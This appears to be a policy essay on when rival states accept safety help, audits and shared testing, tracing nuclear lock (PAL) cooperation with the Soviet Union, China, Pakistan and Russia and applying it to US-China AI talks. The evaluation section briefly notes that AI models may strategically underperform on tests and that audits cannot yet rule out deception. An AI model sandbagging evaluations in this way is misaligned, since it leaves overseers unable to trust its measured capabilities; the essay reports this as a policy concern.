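# Whether rival states accept safety assistance, audits and shared testing

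## Safety assistance, audits and shared testing: what each asks of a rival

States that compete over a dangerous technology still share some of its risks. A nuclear weapon that goes off by accident or is fired without authorization can kill people far from the country that owns it, and could start a war that no government chose. So governments have sometimes helped their rivals make weapons, stockpiles and reactors safer. They have also asked to examine a rival's systems from the inside (an audit), or to run tests on both sides and compare the findings (shared testing). Rivals have accepted some of these requests and refused others. Most of these cases involved nuclear, chemical and biological weapons or civil nuclear power. American and Chinese officials now face similar choices over advanced artificial intelligence (AI).

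Ding (2024), in *Keep your enemies safer*, notes that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together on nuclear safety and security even during the Cold War. Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, said that any new nuclear state should get help in acquiring permissive action links (PALs), which are coded locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone with authority enters the code. The case for giving this help looks strong, because a lock does not add to a weapon's range or explosive power, and everyone within reach of the weapon benefits if a thief or a mutinous officer cannot fire it.

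American practice did not follow the rule. Arms Control Wonk's *No PALs For Paks* (2007), a blog post that quotes a New York Times investigation, reports that the George W. Bush administration declined to share PALs with Pakistan, although the United States had earlier helped France and Russia with sensitive matters of nuclear security. Pakistan's arsenal was among those that most worried outsiders after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the United States did set up a program to help protect it, but the program did not include PALs. The size of the danger is therefore a poor guide to who gets what help, and a better guide is what each request obliges one side to show the other.

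### Locks, sensors and the help to fit them

A safety technology prevents accidents. One example is the environmental sensing device in a nuclear weapon, which blocks arming until its sensors detect the physical conditions of a real launch, such as the sustained acceleration of a missile. A warhead that falls off a truck or lies in a burning aircraft is not exposed to those conditions, so it stays unarmed. A security technology, such as the PAL, prevents theft or unauthorized use.

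A state would probably accept a rival's sensing device more readily than a rival's lock. The sensing device guards against accidents, while the lock guards against unauthorized use, including by the state's own officers, and its designer may know a way around it. But accepting the sensing device still requires some disclosure, because an engineer must know how the weapon flies to set it correctly.

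Safety assistance is knowledge, money or equipment, such as locks and sensors, that one state gives another to make the recipient's technology safer or more secure. In the most limited form, a government publishes the principle of a device and leaves the engineering to the other state. Handing over hardware goes further, and joint work between engineers goes further still, partly because much of the skill is tacit knowledge that people can't learn from documents alone and pick up by working with experts.

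In safety assistance, most of the information goes to the receiver, who learns how the giver protects its own weapons and therefore what an attacker would have to defeat. The giver also learns about the receiver's weapons, and learns more as the help becomes more involved. A foreign engineer who fits a device into a warhead, for example, learns a good deal about the warhead. Either government can stop the exchange, the giver by withholding permission and the receiver by declining the offer.

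Acceptance can look quite ordinary, as it did when the United States and China set up a nuclear security center together near Beijing in 2016. Strategic competition has since derailed official engagement between the two countries on nuclear security, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit in Washington. But in July 2026 the nonprofit and two Chinese organizations hosted an unofficial meeting of experts at the same center.

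### What an auditor gets to see

In an audit, an outsider with agreed access examines a developer's or a state's systems and practices. Nearly all the information flows from the audited party to the auditor, though the auditor's questions reveal something about what the auditor already knows or fears.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that independent private auditors, working under strict confidentiality, examine the companies that build the most capable AI systems. The auditors would receive much the same non-public information that an intelligence service would ask for: the internals of models, details of training, figures on how the company divides up its computing power, records of how it governs itself, and interviews with its staff.

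Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company, and the lowest level already matches the best current practice. At the highest level, auditors could rule out any deception that would affect their conclusions. The top two levels are not yet feasible, technically or organizationally. A customer or an insurer may be content with an audit that catches honest mistakes, but a government that suspects its rival of cheating wants deception ruled out, which no AI audit can yet do.

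Other parts of the design also fit rival states badly. Brundage and colleagues want auditors who are free of commercial and political influence, and a rival government's inspectors are not. An international body or a neutral third country might come closer. They also warn that a finding can become misleading within days or weeks because developers keep changing their systems. Auditors would therefore have to keep watching or keep coming back, so a state that agreed to an AI audit on these terms would be accepting something closer to a standing presence than a visit.

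The party under examination can stop an audit by refusing entry. In AI, both the company and its government usually hold that power, since private companies own most of the leading models and a government may forbid what a company would allow. Accepting an audit means agreeing to a document that sets out what the auditor may see. According to Brundage and colleagues, AI companies that admit outside assessors today typically do so through one-off contracts, and can influence an assessment's timing, scope and publication. Any agreement between rivals would have to settle the same points with less goodwill.

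### Evaluations and shared testing

An evaluation is narrower than an audit. It is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Testers might set a model a series of biology problems, or instruct it to break into a practice computer network, and count how often it succeeds. (Brundage and colleagues use the word more broadly, for measurements of organizations as well as models.)

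The type of access determines what a tester can learn. A tester who works through an interface sends the model requests and reads its replies, while the model stays on the developer's computers. This is enough to measure how the model performs as the developer offers it, including any filters the developer has added. But a suspicious tester may object that the developer can watch the questions come in, and that a low score could mean either that the model lacks the ability or that it has the ability and refuses to use it. The model may also underperform strategically, which Brundage and colleagues expect to become more likely as models become more capable.

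Access to a model's weights, the numerical parameters set during training, removes some of that doubt. Testers who have the weights can run the model on private machines, retrain it to remove its refusals, and study its internal computations. But they can also copy the model and use it for their own purposes. Giving a rival this access effectively hands over the technology being tested, so either side seems unlikely to offer it for its best unpublished model.

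The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, or weights, so anyone can run and test it, including a government that lacks a rival's permission. But the weights do not show how the developer guards its unreleased models or decides what is safe to release, and Brundage and colleagues point out that a developer may keep certain dangerous systems for internal use only. So a government still needs consent to audit the company.

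Shared testing means that two or more states run the same tests, or test one another's systems, and compare results. If each side tests only its own models, it reveals its scores and methods and has to trust the scores the other reports. If they test one another's models, they need less trust but reveal more about their systems.

The tests themselves are also sensitive. A good test of whether a model can help someone build a biological weapon contains knowledge about building one, and Brundage and colleagues note that AI developers already withhold details of their thinking about such threats for fear of misuse. Either side can end shared testing if it stops running the tests or reporting the results. Accepting shared testing would mean agreeing on a set of tests and the conditions for running them, and exchanging the results, which the two governments might well keep secret.

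A national AI testing body is a public institute that evaluates advanced AI models, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States or the AI Security Institute in Britain. Both have tested companies' models before release, and Brundage and colleagues report that this testing found safety problems which the developers then addressed. In talks between rivals, such a body supplies people who can judge whether a test result is meaningful. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that endorsement by the leaders of the United States and China yields "a channel rather than a process" without agencies that can evaluate models, define thresholds and follow through.

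The requests compare as follows.

| Request | Direction of information | Depth of access | Does it need the rival's consent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety assistance | Mostly from giver to receiver; some flows back when engineers work on the receiver's equipment | Ranges from published principles to joint work on hardware | Yes, unless the giver simply publishes what it knows |
| Audit | From the audited party to the auditor | Deep: internal systems, records, staff | Yes |
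| Shared testing, each side on its own models | Both ways: scores and test methods | Shallow | Yes |
| Shared testing, on one another's models | Both ways: behavior through an interface, or the model itself if testers get the weights | Moderate through an interface, very deep with weights | Yes, although a state can test a rival's open-weight model alone |

### Refusing to offer and refusing to accept

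When one state gives another no safety assistance, outsiders can't tell from that alone which side refused. The giver may have refused to offer it, or the receiver to accept it, and a remedy for one refusal can leave the other in place. In Pakistan's case, the newspaper Dawn recounts that Washington decided legal restrictions barred it from sharing PALs, the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that American technology in their warheads could include a secret "kill switch". Changing American law would not have eased that suspicion. Letting Pakistani engineers take apart and inspect a lock might have, but the legal restrictions would have remained.

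Export controls are one legal ground for refusing to give safety assistance. An export-control regime, such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group, is a group of states that coordinate limits on sales of sensitive goods and knowledge. The members agree on lists of items and conditions for selling them, and each government applies the lists through its own licensing system. Because the controls cover knowledge, they can restrict safety advice even when no equipment crosses a border. Under the American "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology to a foreign national counts as an export even if it happens inside the United States.

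Receiving states often appeal to sovereignty, the principle that a state holds final authority on its own territory. Foreign inspectors therefore need the state's consent to enter, which it can give in advance by treaty or case by case. A government may invoke sovereignty out of conviction or to hide its worry about what inspectors would find, and it is hard for outsiders to tell which.

A state can reasonably worry that safety talks will reveal too much to a rival. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that AI safety talks give Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. The officials offered this as a reason for the United States to talk, but it could also lead a Chinese official to say very little.

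Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in May 2026 to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. The previous official talks had taken place in May 2024, according to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that by late September China's commerce ministry had announced that a first session had taken place. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report on a November speech by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as expecting the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange would be shallower than any of the shared testing described above, since officials can explain how they test without giving anyone access to a model. Experts who spoke to VOA, the American government's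 international broadcaster, did not expect the talks to extend to technological cooperation. One of them, the consultant Paul Triolo, said that the durability of even a channel for reporting AI incidents would depend on how the two governments protect sensitive information.

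## When a state offers safety help to a rival

Even exchanging notes on how to test AI models is a form of safety assistance, and a government that offers it has to decide that making a rival safer is worth the effort. The argument for helping is that an accident in one country can harm others. A government may even mistake the accidental explosion of its own warhead for the start of an attack and retaliate, so a state that helps a rival prevent such accidents also protects its own people.

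A state that offers safety help to a rival takes three risks. Other states may notice that building the weapon brings expert help, and build it themselves. The rival may deploy more weapons or keep them closer to launch because it has less to fear from them. Legislators and voters at home may think the government is handing secrets to an enemy. The Kennedy administration had to weigh such risks when it considered telling the Soviet Union about PALs, the coded locks for nuclear weapons.

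### Locks for Soviet missiles, 1961 to 1963

The United States developed the permissive action link (PAL), a coded lock for nuclear weapons, because it was worried about its own weapons. By 1961 it had placed nuclear weapons at allied bases across Europe. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, reports that officials wanted locks to stop an ally from seizing a weapon or a psychotic person from firing one. Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted further shipments until plans for the locks were under way.

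The American military fought the idea. According to the computer scientist Bellovin (2004), officers resented the suggestion that anyone should distrust them and feared the locks would make the weapons less reliable. Kennedy overruled them in June 1962. The Executive Office of the President's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) sets out a crash program by Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, to fit the locks to weapons in Europe. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) followed in March 1963.

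The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made American officials worry about Soviet control of nuclear weapons as well. They knew how much trouble they were having controlling their own weapons, and they had little idea how well the Soviet leadership controlled its officers. If Soviet missiles had no locks, the safety of American cities depended in part on the steadiness of Soviet commanders.

In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Defense Department's general counsel, gave a speech on arms control in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He described in general terms American efforts to prevent accidents and unauthorized use, and he meant Soviet officials to take note. Ding recounts that American scientists also explained the idea to Soviet colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, private meetings where scientists from both blocs discussed nuclear dangers. The Americans passed on the principle of the lock and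 left the engineering to the Soviets, which was feasible because the early locks were fairly simple. This approach also reduced the political risk. Kennedy could hardly have sent engineers to Soviet missile bases two months after the Cuban missile crisis, but an official describing American precautions to an American audience was unlikely to cause a scandal.

Critics' more serious objection, beyond secrecy, was that a reliable lock could make the Soviet arsenal quicker to use. In the early 1960s the Soviet leadership kept many warheads in storage, apart from the missiles, which slowed any launch. A lock would reduce the risk of unauthorized launch, since no commander could fire without the code. Moscow could then mount the warheads and keep the missiles on alert, ready to strike the United States at much shorter notice.

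This deserves less weight if the Soviet Union would have raised its readiness without the locks, and it probably would have. Later in the decade its engineers introduced missiles that could stay fueled for long periods, which gave commanders a strong military reason to keep them ready. Locks also make a missile on alert less dangerous to the other side.

The Soviet Union did adopt code locks for its nuclear weapons. Former Soviet officers and Western analysts have described launch systems that needed codes from the General Staff in Moscow. This is good evidence that Soviet leaders saw the value of the locks, but weaker evidence that they got the idea from the Americans. The Soviet government already posted separate guards over its warheads, so it had its own reasons to want locks. American disclosures about the locks may have led the Soviets to adopt them some years earlier, or may only have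 confirmed what Soviet engineers already planned.

### Condemn, strike or assist

The Soviet Union had tested its first bomb in 1949, so nobody could claim that advice on locks rewarded it for becoming a nuclear power. That charge is harder to answer when the recipient has only just built the weapon. *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (Feaver and Niou, 1996) analyzes the choice the United States faces in that case. It starts from a side effect of the nonproliferation regime, the set of treaties and controls that deny countries the materials for a bomb. A state that defies the regime is more likely to end up with an unsafe arsenal, because it has to build in secret and so can't buy safety components openly or ask foreign experts to check a design.

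When a state acquires nuclear weapons, the United States can (1) uphold the nonproliferation regime and hope to persuade the state to disarm, (2) attack the arsenal, or (3) accept the weapons and help make them safer. Condemning the state leaves an unsafe arsenal in place for as long as persuasion fails, and an attack may miss some of the weapons or start the war it was supposed to prevent. Assistance avoids both dangers but changes what other governments expect.

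Before a state has built a bomb, the United States does best to insist that it will never help make that state's weapons safe, because the prospect of an unsafe arsenal is one reason not to build one. Once the state has the bomb, refusing help no longer prevents it from arming and leaves everyone at greater risk. Other governments can foresee this, so they may doubt from the start that the United States would really refuse.

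Few states are likely to build a bomb because they expect free locks for it. Locks are a small part of the expense, and a state that wants nuclear weapons usually has much stronger reasons, such as a hostile neighbor. Safety assistance probably encourages other states more by signaling acceptance. A country that receives American advice on guarding its warheads can present itself as an accepted nuclear power, and other governments may want that status. The case for assistance is therefore strongest when the recipient will keep its arsenal regardless and few other states are close to building their own.

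### When a safer weapon makes its owner bolder

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that seatbelts and other compulsory safety equipment had not reduced deaths on American roads. He claimed that drivers who felt safer took more risks, and that some of the resulting harm fell on pedestrians. Economists call this risk compensation. Peter Feaver, the political scientist behind the 1996 model, applied the argument to nuclear weapons. A government that doubts its control over its weapons has a reason to keep them few, dismantled or far from the front, and locks that prevent unauthorized use weaken that reason.

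A hypothetical example shows how many extra deployments would cancel the benefit of safety help. Suppose a rival deploys a dangerous weapon ten times a year, with a 2% risk of an accident each time. The expected number of accidents is 10 × 0.02 = 0.20 a year, or one every five years. Safety help then halves the risk to 1%. If the rival still makes ten deployments, the expected number falls to 0.10 a year. If it feels safe enough to make 15, the number is 0.15, and half of the gain is lost. At 20 deployments, the number is back to 0.20, and the giver faces twice as many deployed weapons as before.

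In general, help reduces accidents only if it cuts the risk of each deployment by a larger factor than the number of deployments grows. If it halves the risk, accidents fall as long as deployments less than double. If it cuts the risk from 2% to 1.8%, accidents fall with one extra deployment but not with two.

Help may also make the rival's weapons work better, which is a loss to the giver even if no accident happens. Suppose the giver considers this loss as bad as 0.04 extra accidents a year, which is again an invented figure.

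| Deployments after the help | Expected accidents a year | Reduction from 0.20 | Net benefit after the capability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 15 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 0.00 | −0.04 |

The break-even point has moved from 20 deployments to 16. The calculation still overstates the benefit of helping, because it assumes every accident harms the state giving the help. Many accidents would harm only the country that had them, while the giver bears the full harm of facing a more capable rival.

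### Safety research in a race between two states

The example assumes how the receiver will react. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) model two states racing to deploy a powerful technology to work out when a state would respond to safer technology by taking more risk. Each state has a level of knowledge from 1 to 3 and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. It can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, or (from level 2) deploy a weaker version that it understands better. Deploying the powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster that would hurt the two of them alike. At level 3, a state has mastered the technology and can deploy it without risk.

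The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and a disaster gives each side −1. Here *e* is enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how bad it is to see the rival win. Because *e* is below 1, both states would rather lose than suffer a disaster. The question is how much risk of disaster they will accept to avoid losing.

Stafford and colleagues plot the results for enmities of 0.3 and 0.6, in a race where one state starts at level 2 and the other at level 1. Suppose that a safety discovery cuts the risk of deploying the most powerful version from 22% to 16% per attempt. Solving the model with their other values gives these results:

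| Enmity | Risk of the powerful version | What the two states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 22% | Wait; if the laggard catches up, both deploy the weaker version | about 4% |
| 0.3 | 16% | Always deploy the most powerful version they have | about 17% |
| 0.6 | 22% | Always deploy the most powerful version they have | about 24% |
| 0.6 | 16% | Always deploy the most powerful version they have | about 17% |

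The same discovery makes the mild rivalry about four times as dangerous and the bitter one safer. At an enmity of 0.3, the states won't accept a 22% risk of catastrophe to avoid defeat, but they will accept a 16% risk, so the discovery leads them to use a more dangerous technology. At an enmity of 0.6, they were already using their most dangerous technology, and the discovery only made it safer. This result is a problem for the view that safety assistance should be tried first with friendly rivals. It doesn't make hostility useful, because in the model more enmity never lowers the lowest level of risk that the two states can sustain.

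Sharing safety knowledge can backfire only if the receiver is avoiding its most dangerous option because of the risk, and the improvement is large enough to change its mind but still leaves much of that risk. Stafford and colleagues suggest fully autonomous weapons as a present-day example. Major militaries have refrained from fielding them for fear of horrific mistakes, and a partial advance in safety could persuade governments that the weapons were safe enough to use. In such cases, researchers might do better to wait until they can remove most of the risk before sharing what they know, or to make a less potent version safer so that states choose it instead.

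I would not lean on the exact figures, and neither the direction of the effect nor its size is secure outside the model's assumptions.

The states in the model choose among a few fixed versions of the technology, so a small change in risk can suddenly change their behavior. Each state also knows exactly how advanced the other is. The discovery makes both states' deployments safer at once, whereas a state that shares safety technology it already has changes only the receiver's risk.

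A related model by Trager, Dafoe and others lets developers trade safety against performance along a continuous curve, and its results are less alarming. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains that competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, because developers trade the extra safety for performance. A breakthrough makes the outcome worse than before only under restrictive assumptions, and Modeling Cooperation considers that result highly unlikely in practice. In both models, the developers who benefit most are those who already push performance as far as they practically can. They cannot respond to a safety gain by taking more risk, so for them any improvement reduces the danger. Only large improvements are sure to help cautious developers, because they can still take more risk.

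A similar incentive appears in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which describes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. In the model, low risk sustains perpetual racing and high risk rules it out, which suggests that lowering the risk could restart a race that fear had stopped. In the experiment reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Laboratory participants are a weak stand-in for governments, but the result supports the assumption that a state's position in the race affects how much risk it takes.

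### Help that also makes the rival stronger

A state can share a lock, as in the invented example, without adding much to a rival's capability, but this is harder with AI safety methods. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that safety and capability may be correlated, and that developers can reuse safety advances to make a system more suitable for deployment. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably, for example, would make it both safer and more useful to an army.

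RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the PAL precedent to suggest that Washington may again want to keep a competitor safer in its own interest, but may do better to avoid technical cooperation and discuss risk management protocols or incident reporting. This would do less to advance the rival's capabilities, though it would probably also do less to improve safety. If advice on protocols cut the accident risk in the example from 2% to 1.9%, a single extra deployment would cancel the gain. But such a small change might not alter the receiver's plans.

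A state that offers help can also ask for something in return. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a bargain in which the leader in a technology race shares some of its discoveries and the laggard agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. Its precedent is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that give up nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. In the invented example, a deal that held the rival to ten deployments would preserve the full reduction of 0.10.

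If a leader shares knowledge with a rival in return for the rival staying out of the race, the deal can enforce itself, because the rival remains close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats. A cash deal cannot enforce itself, because the leader will stop paying once it is too far ahead to catch, and the rival, foreseeing this, refuses the deal. Stafford and Trager find that the knowledge-sharing deal can survive even when neither side can monitor the other perfectly. But when the rewards for winning are high, it works only if the gap between the two is neither too large nor too small. A leader far ahead has little reason to share, and a laggard that has almost caught up may prefer to race.

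## What the receiving state fears it will reveal

A leading state can trade knowledge for a laggard's staying out of the race only if the laggard wants the knowledge. A government may want safer weapons but still refuse help with them, because its engineers would have to describe the weapons to foreigners before the foreigners could help much. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding's 2024 article focuses on this problem. He used archives and 20 interviews to compare four cases in which the United States could have shared nuclear safety or security technology, and asked why some of the help reached other states and some did not.

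### From an idea to a part inside the warhead

The first American PALs were essentially combination locks, so the Kennedy administration could share the principle and leave the rest to Soviet engineers. Modern PALs are much harder to share because designers build them deep into the warhead, among the circuits that arm and fire it, so that a thief can't simply bypass them. A drawing would not help much if the receiver's warhead had different wiring and no room for the part. The receiver's engineers would need to know how to fit the lock without making the weapon unreliable, how to test it, and which mistakes the Americans had already made. This knowledge is tacit, so the two sides' engineers would have to work together.

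Joint safety work reveals details about both sides. The receiving state's engineer, for example, has to describe the arming circuits and explain what would happen if the warhead burned or fell off a truck. A rival could use those answers to plan sabotage or estimate how quickly crews could get the weapon ready to fire.

Each government therefore has to trust the other not to exploit what it learns. Ding argues that this trust grows out of earlier technical exchange. Scientists who have worked for years with foreign counterparts on less sensitive problems have some idea of what those counterparts want to know and why. Without that history, scientists can't tell whether a question about a warhead's wiring is meant to improve safety or to gather intelligence.

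Ding classifies cases by the complexity of the technology and the strength of the technical ties between the two states. His four cases can be roughly placed this way, and Pakistan appears twice because it accepted one kind of help and went without the other.

| | Weak technical ties | Strong technical ties |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Help gets through: the idea of the PAL, Soviet Union, 1961–63; basic security equipment, Pakistan | Help gets through |
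| **Complex technology** | Help fails: PALs for China, 1990–99; PALs for Pakistan, 1998–2003 | Help gets through: warhead safety and monitoring, Russia, 1994–2007 |

### What China asked for and what it showed

Chinese weapons scientists wanted PALs well before the period that Ding studies. Hecker (2026), who directed the Los Alamos weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, gives a first-hand account of the contacts in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former Los Alamos director who was by then a private citizen, visited the Chinese nuclear test site at Lop Nur. His hosts let him walk through the tunnels and take home pieces of rock, which interested Los Alamos because the local geology affects how strongly an underground explosion shakes the ground. They asked many questions about American weapons, and Agnew said he told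 them very little, but he carried back their request for help with PALs. Officials at the Department of Energy, which runs the American weapons laboratories, refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it.

Ding counts nine American visits to China between 1990 and 1999 and finds that the Chinese repeated their request for safety assistance. He also finds that Chinese scientists worried about what the Americans would learn about China's warheads, while American officials worried that explaining permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, would reveal how to defeat American ones.

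The Chinese fear is harder to see in Hecker's account. In June 1990 five Americans toured Lop Nur and several sites of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. Three of the five had links to American intelligence analysis, and Hecker says the Chinese knew that only the other two were full-fledged weapons scientists. He calls the access extraordinary. In February 1994 Chinese visitors asked to see the Nevada Test Site in return, and the Department of Energy refused.

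Both accounts can be right. A host decides which tunnels and laboratories to open, and can put sensitive objects away before visitors arrive. An engineer who has to fit a lock into a warhead needs to know more about it than a tour would show. China may have been relaxed about visits and still have had good reason to worry about joint work on the weapon itself.

The Americans learned a good deal even from the visits. In May 1994 Hecker and his colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what they had gathered from years of conversations. They concluded that China had designed its weapons mainly to be reliable and kept them safe through careful handling. The weapons seemed to lack one-point safety, the assurance that an accidental detonation of the conventional explosive at any single point will not cause a significant nuclear explosion. They also seemed to lack insensitive high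 explosives, which are much less likely to go off in a fire or a crash.

A safety engineer needs to know these things to help, but they are also a list of the arsenal's weak points. As far as Hecker recounts, the Americans had compiled that list without examining a warhead. They would have learned far more by fitting permissive action links (PALs).

A full discussion of warhead safety would probably also have brought up the modernization of China's arsenal, which China had reason to keep quiet about. When Hecker led a group to the academy's main center in Mianyang in October 1994, his hosts told him they needed a few more nuclear tests to make their weapons safer. The academy carried out a test at Lop Nur that same week, though Hecker did not know it at the time. He now cites research by Hui Zhang of Harvard, who found that the test demonstrated the main principles of a more advanced generation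 of warheads. China says that it first demonstrated insensitive explosives in a test in July 1996. So the safety work was real, but it went on alongside the modernization.

### The exchange that never reached weapon safety

The formal exchange began in 1994. Prindle (1998), in *The U.S.-China Lab-to-Lab Technical Exchange Program*, traces it to a State Department request that July for the Department of Energy to establish contacts between American and Chinese scientists. Hecker says its origins were less simple, since the laboratories had been building up to it for more than a decade.

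His Chinese hosts had shown particular interest in working on the safety and security of the weapons themselves, but the State Department excluded that work. It limited the program to nonproliferation and to safeguards, the methods for measuring and tracking nuclear material, and officials from six agencies supervised the contacts. Many in Washington were worried about Chinese espionage and about possible Chinese links to the missile and nuclear programs of Pakistan and North Korea.

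Joint projects started in 1997, and in June 1998 the two sides spent a week in Beijing demonstrating a complete system for protecting nuclear material. Hecker and his American colleagues expected that this work, if it went well, would create the trust they needed to return to the harder subject of weapon safety. They were deliberately trying to follow this sequence, which is the one in Ding's theory.

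In 1998 the House of Representatives set up a committee under the Republican congressman Christopher Cox to investigate whether American satellite companies had helped China improve its rockets. In October the committee widened its inquiry to the weapons laboratories. In 1995 an informant had walked into a CIA office in Taiwan with evidence that China held detailed information on the W-88, a warhead for American submarine missiles. The committee finished its classified report in January 1999 and concluded that China had stolen design information on the most advanced American thermonuclear weapons.

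It is less clear that the exchange had anything to do with the theft. *Cox report and the US-China arms control technical exchange program* disputes the suggestion that American and Chinese weapons scientists met unsupervised, and maintains that elaborate controls applied from the start. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos for most of the period and so is hardly a neutral witness, says nobody has ever proved the accusations of Chinese spying there. But a panel under Admiral David Jeremiah, which reported to the director of central intelligence in April 1999, also took a more measured view than the Cox committee. It found that China had obtained classified weapons information by espionage, and had more likely used it to inform its own designs than to copy American warheads. The panel also urged the government to assess how much the laboratory contacts might benefit safety before ending them.

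Congress was not receptive to that, and the Chinese government broke off all contact with the Department of Energy's laboratories for several years. When Hecker went to Beijing in January 2004, Hu Side, a former head of the academy, told him that he wanted the work to resume. But General Qian Shaojun, who was in charge of China's nuclear weapons research and manufacturing, first wanted a senior American official to state in writing that the past cooperation had been legal and mutually beneficial. Linton Brooks, the head of the American nuclear weapons agency, tried several times to arrange this, but the Bush administration would only agree to call the cooperation legal, never beneficial.

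Hu explained to Hecker why the general would not give way, even over something that seemed too small to hold up a program. Chinese media had widely reported the Cox committee's claims, and the public, which knew little about China's weapons program, generally believed them. Scientists whom the state regarded as heroes found that even their friends and relatives thought they had relied on stolen American designs. The government held a gala for them and gave them medals to repair the damage.

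A receiving state can therefore fear a kind of exposure that Ding's theory does not emphasize. Even if an exchange reveals no warhead secrets, it may make the state's scientists look as if they could not have managed without foreign help. A sentence in a letter might have prevented that impression, but stricter rules on what visitors may see would not.

Cooperation continued with China's civilian nuclear institutes. Before the 2008 Olympics, the two countries improved physical protection at 11 facilities that held radioactive material. Hecker believes the weapons sites benefited too, because Chinese civilian experts passed on what they had learned, but he concedes that the Americans lost their direct connection to those sites and can't be sure how much changed. The arrangement suited China because its own people could take American practices into the weapons complex without letting the Americans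 in. The Stanley Foundation's *Strengthening International Nuclear Security Cooperation*, a brief on a 2014 expert meeting, lists Chinese concern about American visits to sensitive facilities among the reasons the cooperation had not grown.

### Pakistan and the hidden switch

Pakistan, which tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, accepted about $100 million of basic American help, including night-vision goggles and equipment for detecting nuclear material. It did not get permissive action links (PALs), the locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Ding finds that the Pakistanis suspected a "kill switch" in the American locks and were also unwilling to give the United States the information it demanded about the design of Pakistani weapons.

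The suspicion about the switch was reasonable on technical grounds. A PAL exists to stop a weapon from working. A supplier who wanted to disable the weapon would only have to add a second way to trigger the lock, perhaps an extra code or a component that fails after a certain date. Modern locks contain electronics, and engineers will find it very hard to prove that a chip they did not design has no hidden function.

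Letting Pakistani engineers take sample locks apart would have reassured Pakistan, but it would also have shown the engineers how the American lock worked. Some American officials already feared that sharing PALs would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons.

The demand for weapon designs would also have been difficult to avoid. An American engineer can't fit a lock into a warhead he knows nothing about, or promise that the warhead will still work afterwards. Because Pakistan's arsenal was small, an enemy who knew how the warheads worked and where they were might hope to seize or destroy most of them, which nobody could have hoped to do with the Soviet Union's thousands of weapons. Night-vision goggles raise none of these problems, because Pakistan could distribute them itself to guards at places the Americans never saw.

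This makes Pakistan the most useful of Ding's cases for judging whether complexity matters. Comparing Pakistan with Russia requires accounting for all the other differences between the two countries. Here, the United States and Pakistan were dealing with each other over the same few years, and help succeeded when it stayed outside the weapon but failed when it had to go inside. However, American officials had also decided that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty barred them from supplying PALs, so Pakistan's fears may not have been the reason that help failed.

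### Russian hardware and American advice

The United States and Russia got around the problem of hidden switches by having the Russians build the equipment themselves. In 1994 the two countries signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, which let their weapons laboratories work together on keeping warheads safe and secure. According to Pregenzer (2011), in *Technical Cooperation in U.S. – China Relations*, its projects included keeping warheads safe in storage, responding to accidents, studying how high explosives age, and making devices that show whether anyone has tampered with a container. She writes that the agreement expired in 2005. Ding follows the case to 2007, and at least one project continued into 2008.

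Ding's main example is TOBOS, a Russian system for monitoring warheads. Pregenzer describes what appears to be the same project, though she does not use the name. Experts at the All-Russia Research Institute of Automatics used only Russian technology to develop an automatic system for monitoring and inventorying warheads. They also built a facility to simulate storage and transport. They then evaluated the design and test results with specialists from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory. The project ended just before a test of the whole system planned for December 2008.

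The Russians had chosen every component, so they had no foreign chip to worry about. The Americans could try out the system in a simulation, which let them give useful advice without going near a deployed warhead. This division of labor probably helps explain why the subject seemed manageable in Moscow. In *Doomed to Cooperate*, a 2016 collection of participants' recollections edited by Hecker, a Russian who had vetted projects for an international science center recalls thinking that warhead safety and security was important and not too sensitive for the two countries to work on.

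The Americans also had to give advice without describing their own weapons. They could do this through what specialists call negative guidance, in which the receiver's engineers explain what they plan to do and the giver's experts say only whether they are on the right track. American experts had used the method with France in the 1970s, and Ding reports that they later used it with Russia. If a Russian engineer proposed a certain way of isolating a circuit, for example, an American could tell him to look elsewhere without saying what the Americans did instead.

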